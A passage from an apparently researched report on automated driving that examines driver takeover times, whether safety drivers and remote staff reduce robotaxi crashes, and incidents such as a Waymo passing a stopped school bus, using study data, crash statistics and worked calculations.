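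The slowest person took 25.7 seconds but might have responded much sooner in an emergency. The delay still matters for design, because a driver who sees no danger may finish reading a paragraph before taking the wheel. These participants also had little time to forget their role, since requests came after only 30 to 45 seconds of automated driving.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

An average takeover time can obscure the drivers most likely to crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a set of slides by two researchers from the meta-analysis, points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Most drivers take around two or three seconds, but some take much longer.

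Suppose that two groups of drivers both average 3.4 seconds, but the second group is more varied. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for response times, the results might look like this:

| Group | Average | Median | Slower than 7 seconds | Slower than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied | 3.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| More varied | 3.4 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 9.6% | 4.0% |

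The typical driver in the second group takes back control faster, but five times as many drivers in that group would miss a ten-second deadline. A company that compared only averages or medians would wrongly choose the second group.

Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and the spread of takeover times rise together (correlation 0.82). Anything that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, therefore also tends to make the slowest takeovers slower.

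At 30 meters per second (67 mph), a car travels 300 meters during a ten-second warning. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until the driver responds.

| Response | Time | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 seconds | 82 meters | 218 meters |
| Slow | 8 seconds | 240 meters | 60 meters |
| No response by the end of the warning | 10 seconds | 300 meters | None |

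A hard stop from 30 meters per second, braking at 7 meters per second squared, takes 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 meters. The average driver can stop easily, but the slow driver hits the obstacle at about 17 mph.

The car can give that driver much more room to stop by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes gently, at 1 meter per second squared, from the moment of the request, it will be traveling at 22 meters per second after eight seconds and will have 92 meters left. A hard stop from that speed takes 35 meters.

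### How much warning is enough?

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

Those recommendations are weak evidence of how much time people need. In 8 of the 11 studies that the review lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A study that compares four seconds with seven and recommends seven shows that people do better with more time, but not that seven seconds is enough.

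The review proposes that carmakers set the time budget by adding a buffer to the time they expect a driver to need. Across the listed studies, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended budgets implied a buffer of 6 seconds. Most of the budget therefore covers the time after the driver's first input, which fits the evidence that people check their mirrors late.

Liang and colleagues also suggest that very long warnings make takeovers worse, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The evidence for this is weaker than that against short warnings. The studies they cite mostly find that extra time eventually stops improving safety, and the decline they propose partly reflects inefficiency and annoyance. One study found that elderly drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. A car could avoid some false alarms by announcing early that a takeover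 is coming and issuing a more urgent signal later.

A car can give the driver more time to take over only if it can predict the problem. It can predict where its freeway route ends, and it may have a forecast of heavy rain. But to give a 12-second warning of an obstacle while traveling at 30 meters per second, it must detect the obstacle from 360 meters away, which it can't do if a truck is blocking its view.

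### Better alerts and predictions of readiness

Since the car can't always give more time, some researchers have tried to make drivers respond faster. The meta-analysis found that a sound or vibration cut the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request, but each of these comparisons relied on five or fewer studies. The gain was much smaller in a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which the 2026 review tabulates. People watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request, 2.23 to a sound and 1.88 to a visual request combined with vibration. Adding vibration to the visual request therefore saved 0.54 seconds, or about 16 meters at 30 meters per second. The faster response is useful, but the driver still has to understand the traffic.

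Other researchers want the car to predict how ready its driver is and adjust the warning. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. Each driver had seven seconds to avoid a crash ahead, while the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover went, first from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and then adding measures of two other factors.

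The first factor was situational awareness, or how well the driver perceived the scene and could anticipate what would happen. Drivers with greater awareness responded faster. The second was spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. It had more influence on the quality of the takeover, including how smoothly people drove and how satisfied they were with the result.

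This supports judging speed and quality separately, but a car couldn't use the whole model. The researchers measured both factors partly with questionnaires that drivers filled in after each takeover. A car has to choose its warning before the takeover, so it could use only the signals available then, such as where the driver is looking and whether they are holding anything.

Signals from the body may be harder to interpret. Azimi and colleagues recorded sweating, heart rate and brain activity while drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or did nothing else. Drivers had fewer bursts of sweating in total during the two tasks than with no task, though the rate per minute did not differ significantly. A rule that more sweating means a busier driver would have failed here. Neither experiment adjusted the warning to the driver's state, so neither could measure how many crashes or late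 responses this would prevent.

### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between basic and realistic simulators, but they put real cars in the same category as simulators with moving platforms. Their result therefore can't show that people respond as fast on a road as in a simulator.

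The 2026 review cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The reviewers calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained employees already watching the road, so they would have had fewer steps to complete than someone playing Tetris. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that simulators make people slower.

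Simulators could also make people look faster than they would be in everyday use. Participants know researchers are testing them, and they often get several requests within an hour. The second takeover in an experiment is about a second faster than the first, but the owner of a reliable car might go months between urgent requests. Participants are also often young, with an average age of about 28 in both Gold and colleagues' and Azimi and colleagues' experiments.

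Sleepiness is another difference between experiments and real driving. The main experiment by Kuehn and colleagues used drives of only about five minutes. In early results from their second study, drivers with nothing else to do had trouble staying alert during long automated drives, especially if they had slept badly. But real danger may prompt a faster response than a simulated crash.

Comparisons between conditions should carry over to real roads better than the exact times. A handheld device probably slows drivers there too, because they still have to put it down. The share of drivers who would miss a ten-second deadline is much less certain, because it depends on rare slow responses that a study of 30 or 60 people can easily miss.

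### What the car does if nobody answers

Level 3 rules have to allow for those slow responses. UN Regulation No. 157 calls the car's request a transition demand. If the driver does not take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning its emergency stopping procedure, unless it has a severe fault. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 meters per second squared.

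At 30 meters per second, the car covers 300 meters in those ten seconds if it keeps its speed, and another 113 meters while it brakes at that limit. It must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching an event it can foresee, such as the end of a permitted road. The rules require the car to respond to a sudden danger without relying on the driver. It has to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane, so it may not leave the whole emergency to a distracted person the way Gold and colleagues' simulated car did.

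Some drivers will not take back control within ten seconds. Kuehn and colleagues' simulated car stopped if the driver had not taken over by then, and it had to do so for some participants. A level 3 car that follows Regulation 157 likewise has a limited fallback of its own. But stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and the system still depends on the driver to prevent most such stops.

If a level 4 car can perform its own fallback safely in every situation it was built for, a slow response to a takeover request delays the passenger but doesn't cause a crash. The risk then depends on how safely the car stops rather than on how much human takeover times vary.

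Responding to an alert too quickly could still cause a crash. If a level 4 car lets a passenger take the wheel two seconds after an alert, it may pass control from a working system to someone who has not yet looked in the mirrors. Kuehn and colleagues recommend that the automation stay on until the driver has clearly signaled readiness. There is little reason for a level 4 car to hand over sooner, because it does not urgently need the driver.

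### Takeovers that the car did not request

People also take over when the car hasn't asked them to. They may have seen a hazard that the system missed, or wrongly believe that it missed one. They may also feel uneasy or just want to drive.

Experiments mostly cover requested takeovers. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which people responded to a request or a critical event, and 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a request. Kuehn and colleagues told participants to take over only when the car asked. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of their original 513 takeovers because the participant had acted before the request or forgotten to press a button.

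Researchers can't time a response to a request that hasn't come, so it is reasonable for these studies to exclude interventions made before a request. But this removes the cases that would show how often people intervene needlessly, which matters because a needless intervention can itself cause a crash. The experiments also start with a situation that the automation can't handle, so taking over is always the right decision, whereas in a good level 4 car it will often be safer to leave the system alone.

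The times may not apply to people who take over without a request either. These people have usually been looking at the road and may already understand the scene, so they should maneuver more smoothly than someone who has just put down a tablet. But they have no alert to prompt them to act, and can lose several seconds wondering whether the car will respond.

Regulation 157 guards against some mistaken inputs at level 3. A driver has to turn the wheel with more than a minimum force to override the automation, which prevents accidental overrides. The car may also weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. These protections can't stop a driver from deliberately taking over when the automation would have responded correctly.

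## Do trained safety drivers lower the crash rate?

Safety drivers take over whenever they think the car is about to make a mistake, without waiting for a takeover request. Each time, they may prevent a crash, cause one or make no difference. Waymo's data suggest that in 2019 its safety drivers prevented more collisions than they caused. Other comparisons of cars with and without safety drivers conflict, mainly because companies use the two kinds of car on different roads and with different software.

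### What Waymo's cars would have done alone

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, taught them defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. This regime was much stricter than Uber's before the Tempe crash.

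The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, wanted to know what would have happened if the operators had not taken over. They simulated this in four steps:

1. They took the software version that the car had been running, gave it the car's position and speed just before the takeover, and simulated what it would have done over the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any point with the recorded position of another road user.
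3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved. A driver behind a Waymo that slows down, for instance, will usually slow down too.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. In 27 cases the operator had avoided a contact, and in two more had made a real contact milder. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated contacts, using the higher, simulated severity.

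| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, with airbag deployment | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the 18 actual contacts happened during a separate 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Excluding it and adding back the two milder contacts gives 19 actual contacts with an operator on board, or 3.1 per million miles. Without operators there would have been 27 more, for a total of 46, or 7.5 per million miles. The operators therefore seem to have reduced contacts by 59%.

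The safety drivers lowered the crash rate mostly by preventing collisions that other drivers' mistakes would have caused. All five simulated collisions with an airbag deployment began with another driver's error. In one, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The safety driver avoided it. In the simulation of what would have happened otherwise, the software braked the Waymo to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

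In some of the milder cases, the Waymo's own maneuver contributed to the problem. Four times, a driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing to turn right. The operator took over each time. Otherwise, the software would have turned and hit the passing car.

Software errors may have mattered more in earlier years. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that Waymo's cars had 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all the other driver's fault. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes if the safety driver had been unable to take control, all caused by the automated car.

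### How reliable is the simulation?

In the simulation, each road user responds to a given situation in one fixed way, but real people vary. An alert driver might have avoided a collision that the simulation predicted, and a distracted driver might have hit a Waymo when the simulation predicted no collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and describe the results as informative but not definitive.

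Waymo also owns the model, so outsiders can't rerun the takeovers with different assumptions. A company that wants to remove its safety drivers has a reason to prefer a model that predicts few collisions without them. Such a bias would make the drivers look less useful than they were, so it wouldn't explain their apparent benefit.

More importantly, the study doesn't separately count the contacts that operators caused. But even if operators had caused all 19 real contacts, they would still have prevented more than they caused. They probably caused few, because in most of the 19 another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stopped. Schwall and colleagues don't say how long after a takeover they kept counting contacts, so they may have left out some later ones.

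The driverless miles are too few to check the simulation. One contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with a long-run rate of 0.4 to 86 per million miles, a range that includes the rates both with and without operators.

Operators also had many chances to do harm. If 29 takeovers were less than 0.1% of the total, operators took over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Only a tiny fraction of these takeovers were related to safety. But if one in 1,000 had caused a contact that the software would have avoided, those contacts would have canceled the whole benefit.

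### The Mountain View collision

On the morning of October 19, 2018, a Waymo test driver caused the kind of crash he was there to prevent. According to the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*, which Waymo filled in, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car to the left of the minivan began to move into the middle lane to get around the truck.

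The test driver of a Waymo minivan "took manual control of the AV out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right lane. A motorcyclist traveling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake the minivan. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided in clear weather on a dry road, and the injured rider was taken to the hospital.

In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, chief executive John Krafcik wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist. The software had been tracking both the motorcycle and the merging car and, according to Waymo's simulation, would have avoided both by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane.

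The software would probably have avoided the motorcycle, because a car that stays in its lane is unlikely to hit someone passing in the next one. It is harder to judge whether it would also have avoided the merging car, since that depends on what the other driver would have done. Even if the two cars had scraped sides at about 20 mph, the harm would probably have been less than in the motorcycle collision.

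Waymo's account doesn't mention any independent check of the simulation or the distance by which the software would have missed either vehicle. The crash happened days before the DMV allowed Waymo to test cars without drivers in California, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article on GovTech. Waymo therefore had a commercial interest in showing that its software was safer than the person supervising it.

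The crash shows that a trained and attentive safety driver can injure someone by taking over, but not how often this happens. Crash counts can easily miss such cases. Waymo marked the vehicle as being in "conventional mode" even though the automated driving system had been driving moments before, so a count of only autonomous-mode crashes would have left it out.

### Insurance claims with and without a specialist

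*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), the first study by Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims when a person was supervising the ADS with claims when it drove alone. It covered Phoenix and San Francisco from January 2018 to August 2023, and also included miles that Waymo's trained specialists drove manually. The table gives claims per million miles, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

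| Who was driving | Miles (millions) | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, with the ADS off | 14.4 | 2.22 (1.52–3.13) | 0.55 (0.24–1.09) |
| ADS, with a specialist watching | 35.2 | 0.17 (0.06–0.37) | 0.09 (0.02–0.25) |
| ADS alone | 3.9 | 0.78 (0.16–2.27) | 0 (0–0.95) |

Ordinary drivers in the same places had 3.17 to 3.34 property-damage claims and 1.01 to 1.11 bodily-injury claims per million miles, depending on how each group's miles were split between the two cities.

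The supervised ADS had 78% fewer property-damage claims per mile than the ADS alone, but this comparison is based on only nine claims, six with a specialist and three without. If the true rates were equal, the ADS alone would have three or more of the nine claims about 5% of the time. The injury data are even weaker evidence about the effect of supervision. The ADS alone had no bodily-injury claims in 3.9 million miles, which would happen 72% of the time at the supervised rate.

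The two groups may have driven on different streets within each city or at different times of day, which could explain the difference in property damage because the study doesn't adjust for either. The mix of cities probably doesn't explain it, because the human benchmarks for the two groups, which account for that mix, differ by only 3%. Newer software is also an unlikely explanation. It should have helped the driverless cars, because nearly all of their miles came after 2020, while the supervised miles began in 2018.

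The researchers counted a crash as supervised if the ADS had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This rule is fair because it includes most crashes that a hurried takeover might cause. A crash like the one in Mountain View would probably have counted as supervised.

When the specialists drove manually, they had 13 times as many property-damage claims per mile as when they supervised the ADS. Their driving skill therefore can't explain the low claim rate under supervision. However, Waymo used the manual miles to collect data, so those miles may have included less familiar streets.

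More driverless data have since narrowed the gap. The follow-up study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, is the 25.3-million-mile comparison with newer cars described earlier.

| Reduction compared with all human drivers | Supervised ADS, first study | ADS alone, first study | ADS alone, follow-up study |
|---|---|---|---|
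| Property-damage claims | 95% | 76% | 88% |
| Bodily-injury claims | 92% | 100% | 92% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because the follow-up study added Los Angeles and Austin and used later software. It also had no supervised group, so the study couldn't be used to repeat the comparison directly. If the figures were fully comparable, a specialist would still prevent more than half of the property-damage claims but none of the bodily-injury claims.

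### Four companies in San Francisco

Crash reports from San Francisco are less favorable to supervision. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, by Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, compares Uber's human drivers, supervised automated cars and driverless cars from two companies. The comparison excludes freeways.

| Fleet | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
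|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised automated cars | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo cars | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, free rides | 0.5 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, paid rides | 0.3 | 17 | 63.9 |

The supervised cars crashed slightly more often than Waymo's driverless cars and about 74% less often than Cruise's. These differences don't show whether safety drivers reduce crashes, because the supervised group combines cars from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Lyft, whose systems were at different stages of development. A valid comparison would need separate supervised and driverless rates for each company.

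The reporting rules differed too. The supervised crashes come from reports to the California DMV, which cover crashes with some damage or injury. Most of the driverless crashes come from reports to NHTSA, which at that time required companies to report any physical contact. This difference makes the driverless cars look worse. On the other hand, they drove more at night, when they would have met fewer other road users.

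In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes (18%), the safety driver had switched off the ADS just before impact. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a similar finding from a study of 114 California crash reports, in which crashes after the driver took over were among the most common types.

Many of these takeovers may have been late attempts to avoid a crash rather than the cause of one. Chen and Shladover cite research by Song and colleagues on the events leading up to crashes, which found that 68% of takeovers happened when a collision was otherwise imminent. If the same share applied in San Francisco, about 18 of the 26 takeovers would have been failed attempts to avoid a crash, and about eight might have caused one.

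Companies don't file a crash report when no crash happens, so crash reports include every harmful takeover that led to a reportable crash but none of the takeovers that prevented one. Counting takeovers in these reports therefore makes safety drivers look worse than they are.

### Tesla's robotaxis before and after the monitors

Tesla has run its robotaxis both with and without safety monitors in less than two years. When the service began in Austin in June 2025, a monitor rode in each car, usually in the front passenger seat. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November. By mid-January 2026, there had been 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, based on mileage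 the news site Electrek estimated from Tesla's earnings report.

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July, its head of AI said that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This does not mean zero crashes, because Tesla had already reported several driverless crashes to NHTSA.

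The most recent count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), in a newsletter critical of Tesla. It found 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data through September, over nearly two million miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the 24 put someone in the hospital. By September, the total for cars with monitors had risen to 19 crashes, two of which caused injuries.

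| Tesla's robotaxis | Crashes | Estimated miles | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 17.5 (9.6–29.4) |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 12 (7.7–17.9) |

The crash rate was about 31% lower without monitors, but the intervals overlap and chance could easily explain the difference. The jump in August isn't clear evidence of worsening safety either. If both mileage figures are right, the driverless fleet drove about 1.6 million miles in the ten weeks after Tesla's July announcement, four times as far as in the previous six months.

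Even a much larger difference wouldn't show what the monitors contributed. Tesla updated its software during this period, and it could remove monitors first from the cars and areas where it expected the fewest problems. A monitor in the passenger seat also can't do everything a safety driver can. In at least two of the monitored crashes, a remote employee was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

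The vehicles have changed as well. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, says the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Some of these may be among the 24 in Motorhead's count. Without the Cybercab's own mileage, we can't tell whether eight crashes is high for the distance driven.

On June 16, 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting crashes, as Teoh and colleagues explain. Tesla's service opened after that, so the same rule covers its cars with and without monitors, and the change doesn't bias the comparison between them.

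### Why supervised cars can look worse than they are

Companies usually use safety drivers where they trust the system least, such as with a new software version, in a new city or on a difficult type of road, and remove them once the system performs well. Supervised cars therefore often drive in harder conditions or with less proven software than driverless ones.

Suppose that safety drivers halve the crash rate everywhere, and that the two fleets do different kinds of driving:

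| | Crashes per million miles alone | Crashes per million miles with a safety driver | Share of driverless fleet's miles | Share of supervised fleet's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature software, easy roads | 2 | 1 | 95% | 20% |
| New software, hard roads | 10 | 5 | 5% | 80% |

The driverless fleet has 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4 crashes per million miles, and the supervised fleet has 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. Safety drivers prevented half the crashes the supervised fleet would otherwise have had, but comparing the two totals would suggest that they increased crashes by 75%.

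Waymo has suspended driverless rides on freeways but still tests there with staff behind the wheel. Its supervised cars therefore drive at high speeds and through freeway construction zones, which its driverless cars currently avoid.

The bias can also favor supervised cars. A company may send them around quiet, familiar routes while its driverless cars pick up passengers from crowded curbs. This might explain part of the supervised cars' advantage in the first Swiss Re study. Without detailed mileage, an outsider can't tell which bias is larger. IIHS's data include 25 police-reportable crashes involving supervised Waymo cars, but Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for supervised cars.

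### A trial that would settle the question

The best way to remove these biases would be a randomized trial. Each day, a company would randomly choose which cars carried a safety driver, using cars with the same hardware, software and service area. The dispatch system would assign trips without regard to whether a car had a safety driver. Both groups would then face a similar mix of difficult streets, busy hours and bad weather.

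Researchers would count every crash in each group, including those that followed a takeover. People judging crash severity should not know whether a safety driver was present. The company would also have to publish both groups' mileage and agree in advance on which outcomes to compare.

The main difficulty is how far each group would need to drive. The table shows the distance each group needs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

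| Outcome | Rate without a safety driver, per million miles | Assumed rate with one | Miles needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact, as in Waymo's 2019 simulation | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 million |
| Police-reportable crashes, halved | 1.28 | 0.64 | 37 million |
| Police-reportable crashes, 25% lower | 1.28 | 0.96 | 172 million |

At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, with half the fleet in each group, the shortest of these trials would take about two weeks and would test whether safety drivers still reduce contacts as much as the 2019 simulation suggested. Most of those contacts would be too minor to hurt anyone. Detecting a 50% drop in police-reportable crashes would take about four and a half months. If each safety driver covers 50,000 miles a year, Waymo would need about 2,000 of them throughout the trial.

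Such a trial would be ethical only for a system that regulators already allow to drive without a safety driver, since leaving the seat empty in a prototype would endanger the public. Researchers will have to keep using simulation for immature systems. Companies could make the simulation results much more convincing by giving outside researchers the sensor logs from every takeover. The researchers could then vary how other road users respond, and count the collisions that safety drivers caused as well as those they prevented.

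## Do remote staff make driverless cars safer?

A company that removes the safety driver from a car still employs people who can help the car remotely. Most are remote assistants, who answer queries from the car while the automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a few are remote drivers, who can steer and brake the car themselves. A remote driver can hit something directly, and a remote assistant can do harm by giving a wrong answer that the car acts on.

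In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. Their replies describe the job in more detail than companies had before, though the companies were trying to reassure a critic. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

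### From the car's question to the answer

Waymo's reply to Markey describes a request roughly as follows:

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do so even if it could confidently go on alone.
2. The company's software passes the question to a free assistant who has a certificate for that kind of request.
3. The assistant studies the scene and answers, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
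4. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors now show, then follows it, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to a shared pool and waits for the next request, usually from another car.

Remote assistants respond in "a matter of seconds" on average. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo says the system usually resolves the question itself before the assistant responds.

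Companies show their remote assistants different information. Motional's staff see images and data from the car's exterior sensors but nothing from the cabin. Zoox's staff also see the ADS's planned next actions, which could help them notice a mistake.

In one example from Waymo, a car delayed following a path suggested by remote staff because a cyclist was about to cross it. The ADS remains responsible for avoiding collisions throughout, and Waymo does not design its requests for remote help to deal with sudden hazards. If nobody answers a request, an Aurora truck should pull off the freeway by itself. A Motional car that loses its connection should come to a controlled stop.

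Each request gives remote assistants a specific task, so declining attention should be less of a problem for them than for safety drivers. But they can't catch an error that the ADS hasn't detected.

The ADS's ability to reject guidance from remote staff is also limited. It can check a suggested path for obstacles with its own sensors, but when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, the answer is much harder for it to check.

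### How far a car travels during the delay

Remote driving involves a delay because images must travel from the car to the driver and commands must travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Waymo doesn't drive its cars remotely, but its connections suggest what delays remote driving would involve. A signal between a car and a center typically takes 150 milliseconds if the center is in America and 250 milliseconds if it is abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in that time, and in the five seconds that a remote assistant might take to answer a question.

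| Speed | In 0.3 seconds | In 0.5 seconds | In 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 meters | 2.2 meters | 22 meters |
| 30 mph | 4.0 meters | 6.7 meters | 67 meters |
| 65 mph | 8.7 meters | 14.5 meters | 145 meters |

The distance the car travels while a remote driver reacts adds to the first two distances. If a car at 30 mph needs a remote assistant's answer to avoid a collision, the assistant has no realistic chance of preventing it.

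Remote drivers also have a narrower view than someone in the car, because they see only what the cameras send. They can't feel the car brake or lean, and they may have to infer from the picture that a wheel has touched the curb, which someone in the driver's seat would notice immediately.

Companies can reduce these risks by keeping remote driving slow. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. It described this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or first responder to reach it. A hard stop from 10 mph takes about 1.4 meters. A 0.3-second delay nearly doubles that distance, but the total is still under 3 meters.

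Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to go forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

### Tesla's crashes under remote drivers

Two of Tesla's robotaxi crashes in Austin happened while a remote employee was driving. In July 2025, the safety monitor in one car asked for help. Engadget reports that the remote driver took over, sped up, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, but both had a monitor on board.

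The newsletter Motorhead counted five crashes under remote drivers in NHTSA's data by November 2026, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. It blames Tesla for all five, and found no crash under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. In four of the five crashes, according to Tesla, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took control.

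Remote drivers were driving in five of the 43 crashes Motorhead counted for Tesla's robotaxis, a large share given that the company calls remote driving rare. Even if they had covered 1% of the robotaxis' miles, which would be a lot at such low speeds, they would have crashed about 13 times as often per mile as the rest of the fleet. However, remote drivers take over where the ADS is stuck, such as in a narrow gap beside a construction site, where anyone would be more likely to hit something.

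The speed limit makes these crashes less harmful, because a car at 9 mph has less than a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. But a remote driver still hit a barricade at almost the highest speed allowed. An employee in the driver's seat would probably have hit fewer fences and barricades, but the car would have blocked the road until the employee arrived.

The federal data may not include every such crash. Motorhead says that Tesla failed to mark a remote operator in two of the five reports, so only the written accounts showed who was driving. Jang found the opposite problem with Cruise, which marked its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Searching the data for remote operators would therefore miss some crashes under remote drivers and include others in which nobody was driving remotely.

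The written accounts are incomplete too. Jang found 512 crashes for which companies named a police agency elsewhere in their reports, but the written account didn't mention the police in at least 237 of them. Companies may also leave out remote staff. In its reply to Markey, Tesla didn't answer his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although both of the Austin crashes described by Engadget had already happened.

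### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest documented error by a remote assistant happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

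A Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The Waymo had stopped correctly, and it drove on after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Without that answer, it might have waited until the bus left, though it might also have driven on without it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained what the assistant could see.

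In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection had sent outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation for the unsafe advice. The assistant was working in Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a bus is standing still. Markey makes a better point in asking why the car followed the advice. Waymo programs its cars to reject unsafe paths, but passing the bus was unsafe mainly because of the signals the car had asked about.

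One remedy would be to guard more carefully against an assistant wrongly saying that a school bus's signals are off, because the car may then drive past while a child is crossing. Wrongly saying that the signals are on only makes the car wait for perhaps a minute. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a stopped school bus, or make the car wait whenever its own sensors still detect a stop arm.

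### Software caused earlier violations

Waymo attributes a series of school-bus violations to its software in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so remote assistance doesn't explain the whole problem.

Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of no collisions and 12 citations related to this behavior from September 25 to November 14, 2025. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

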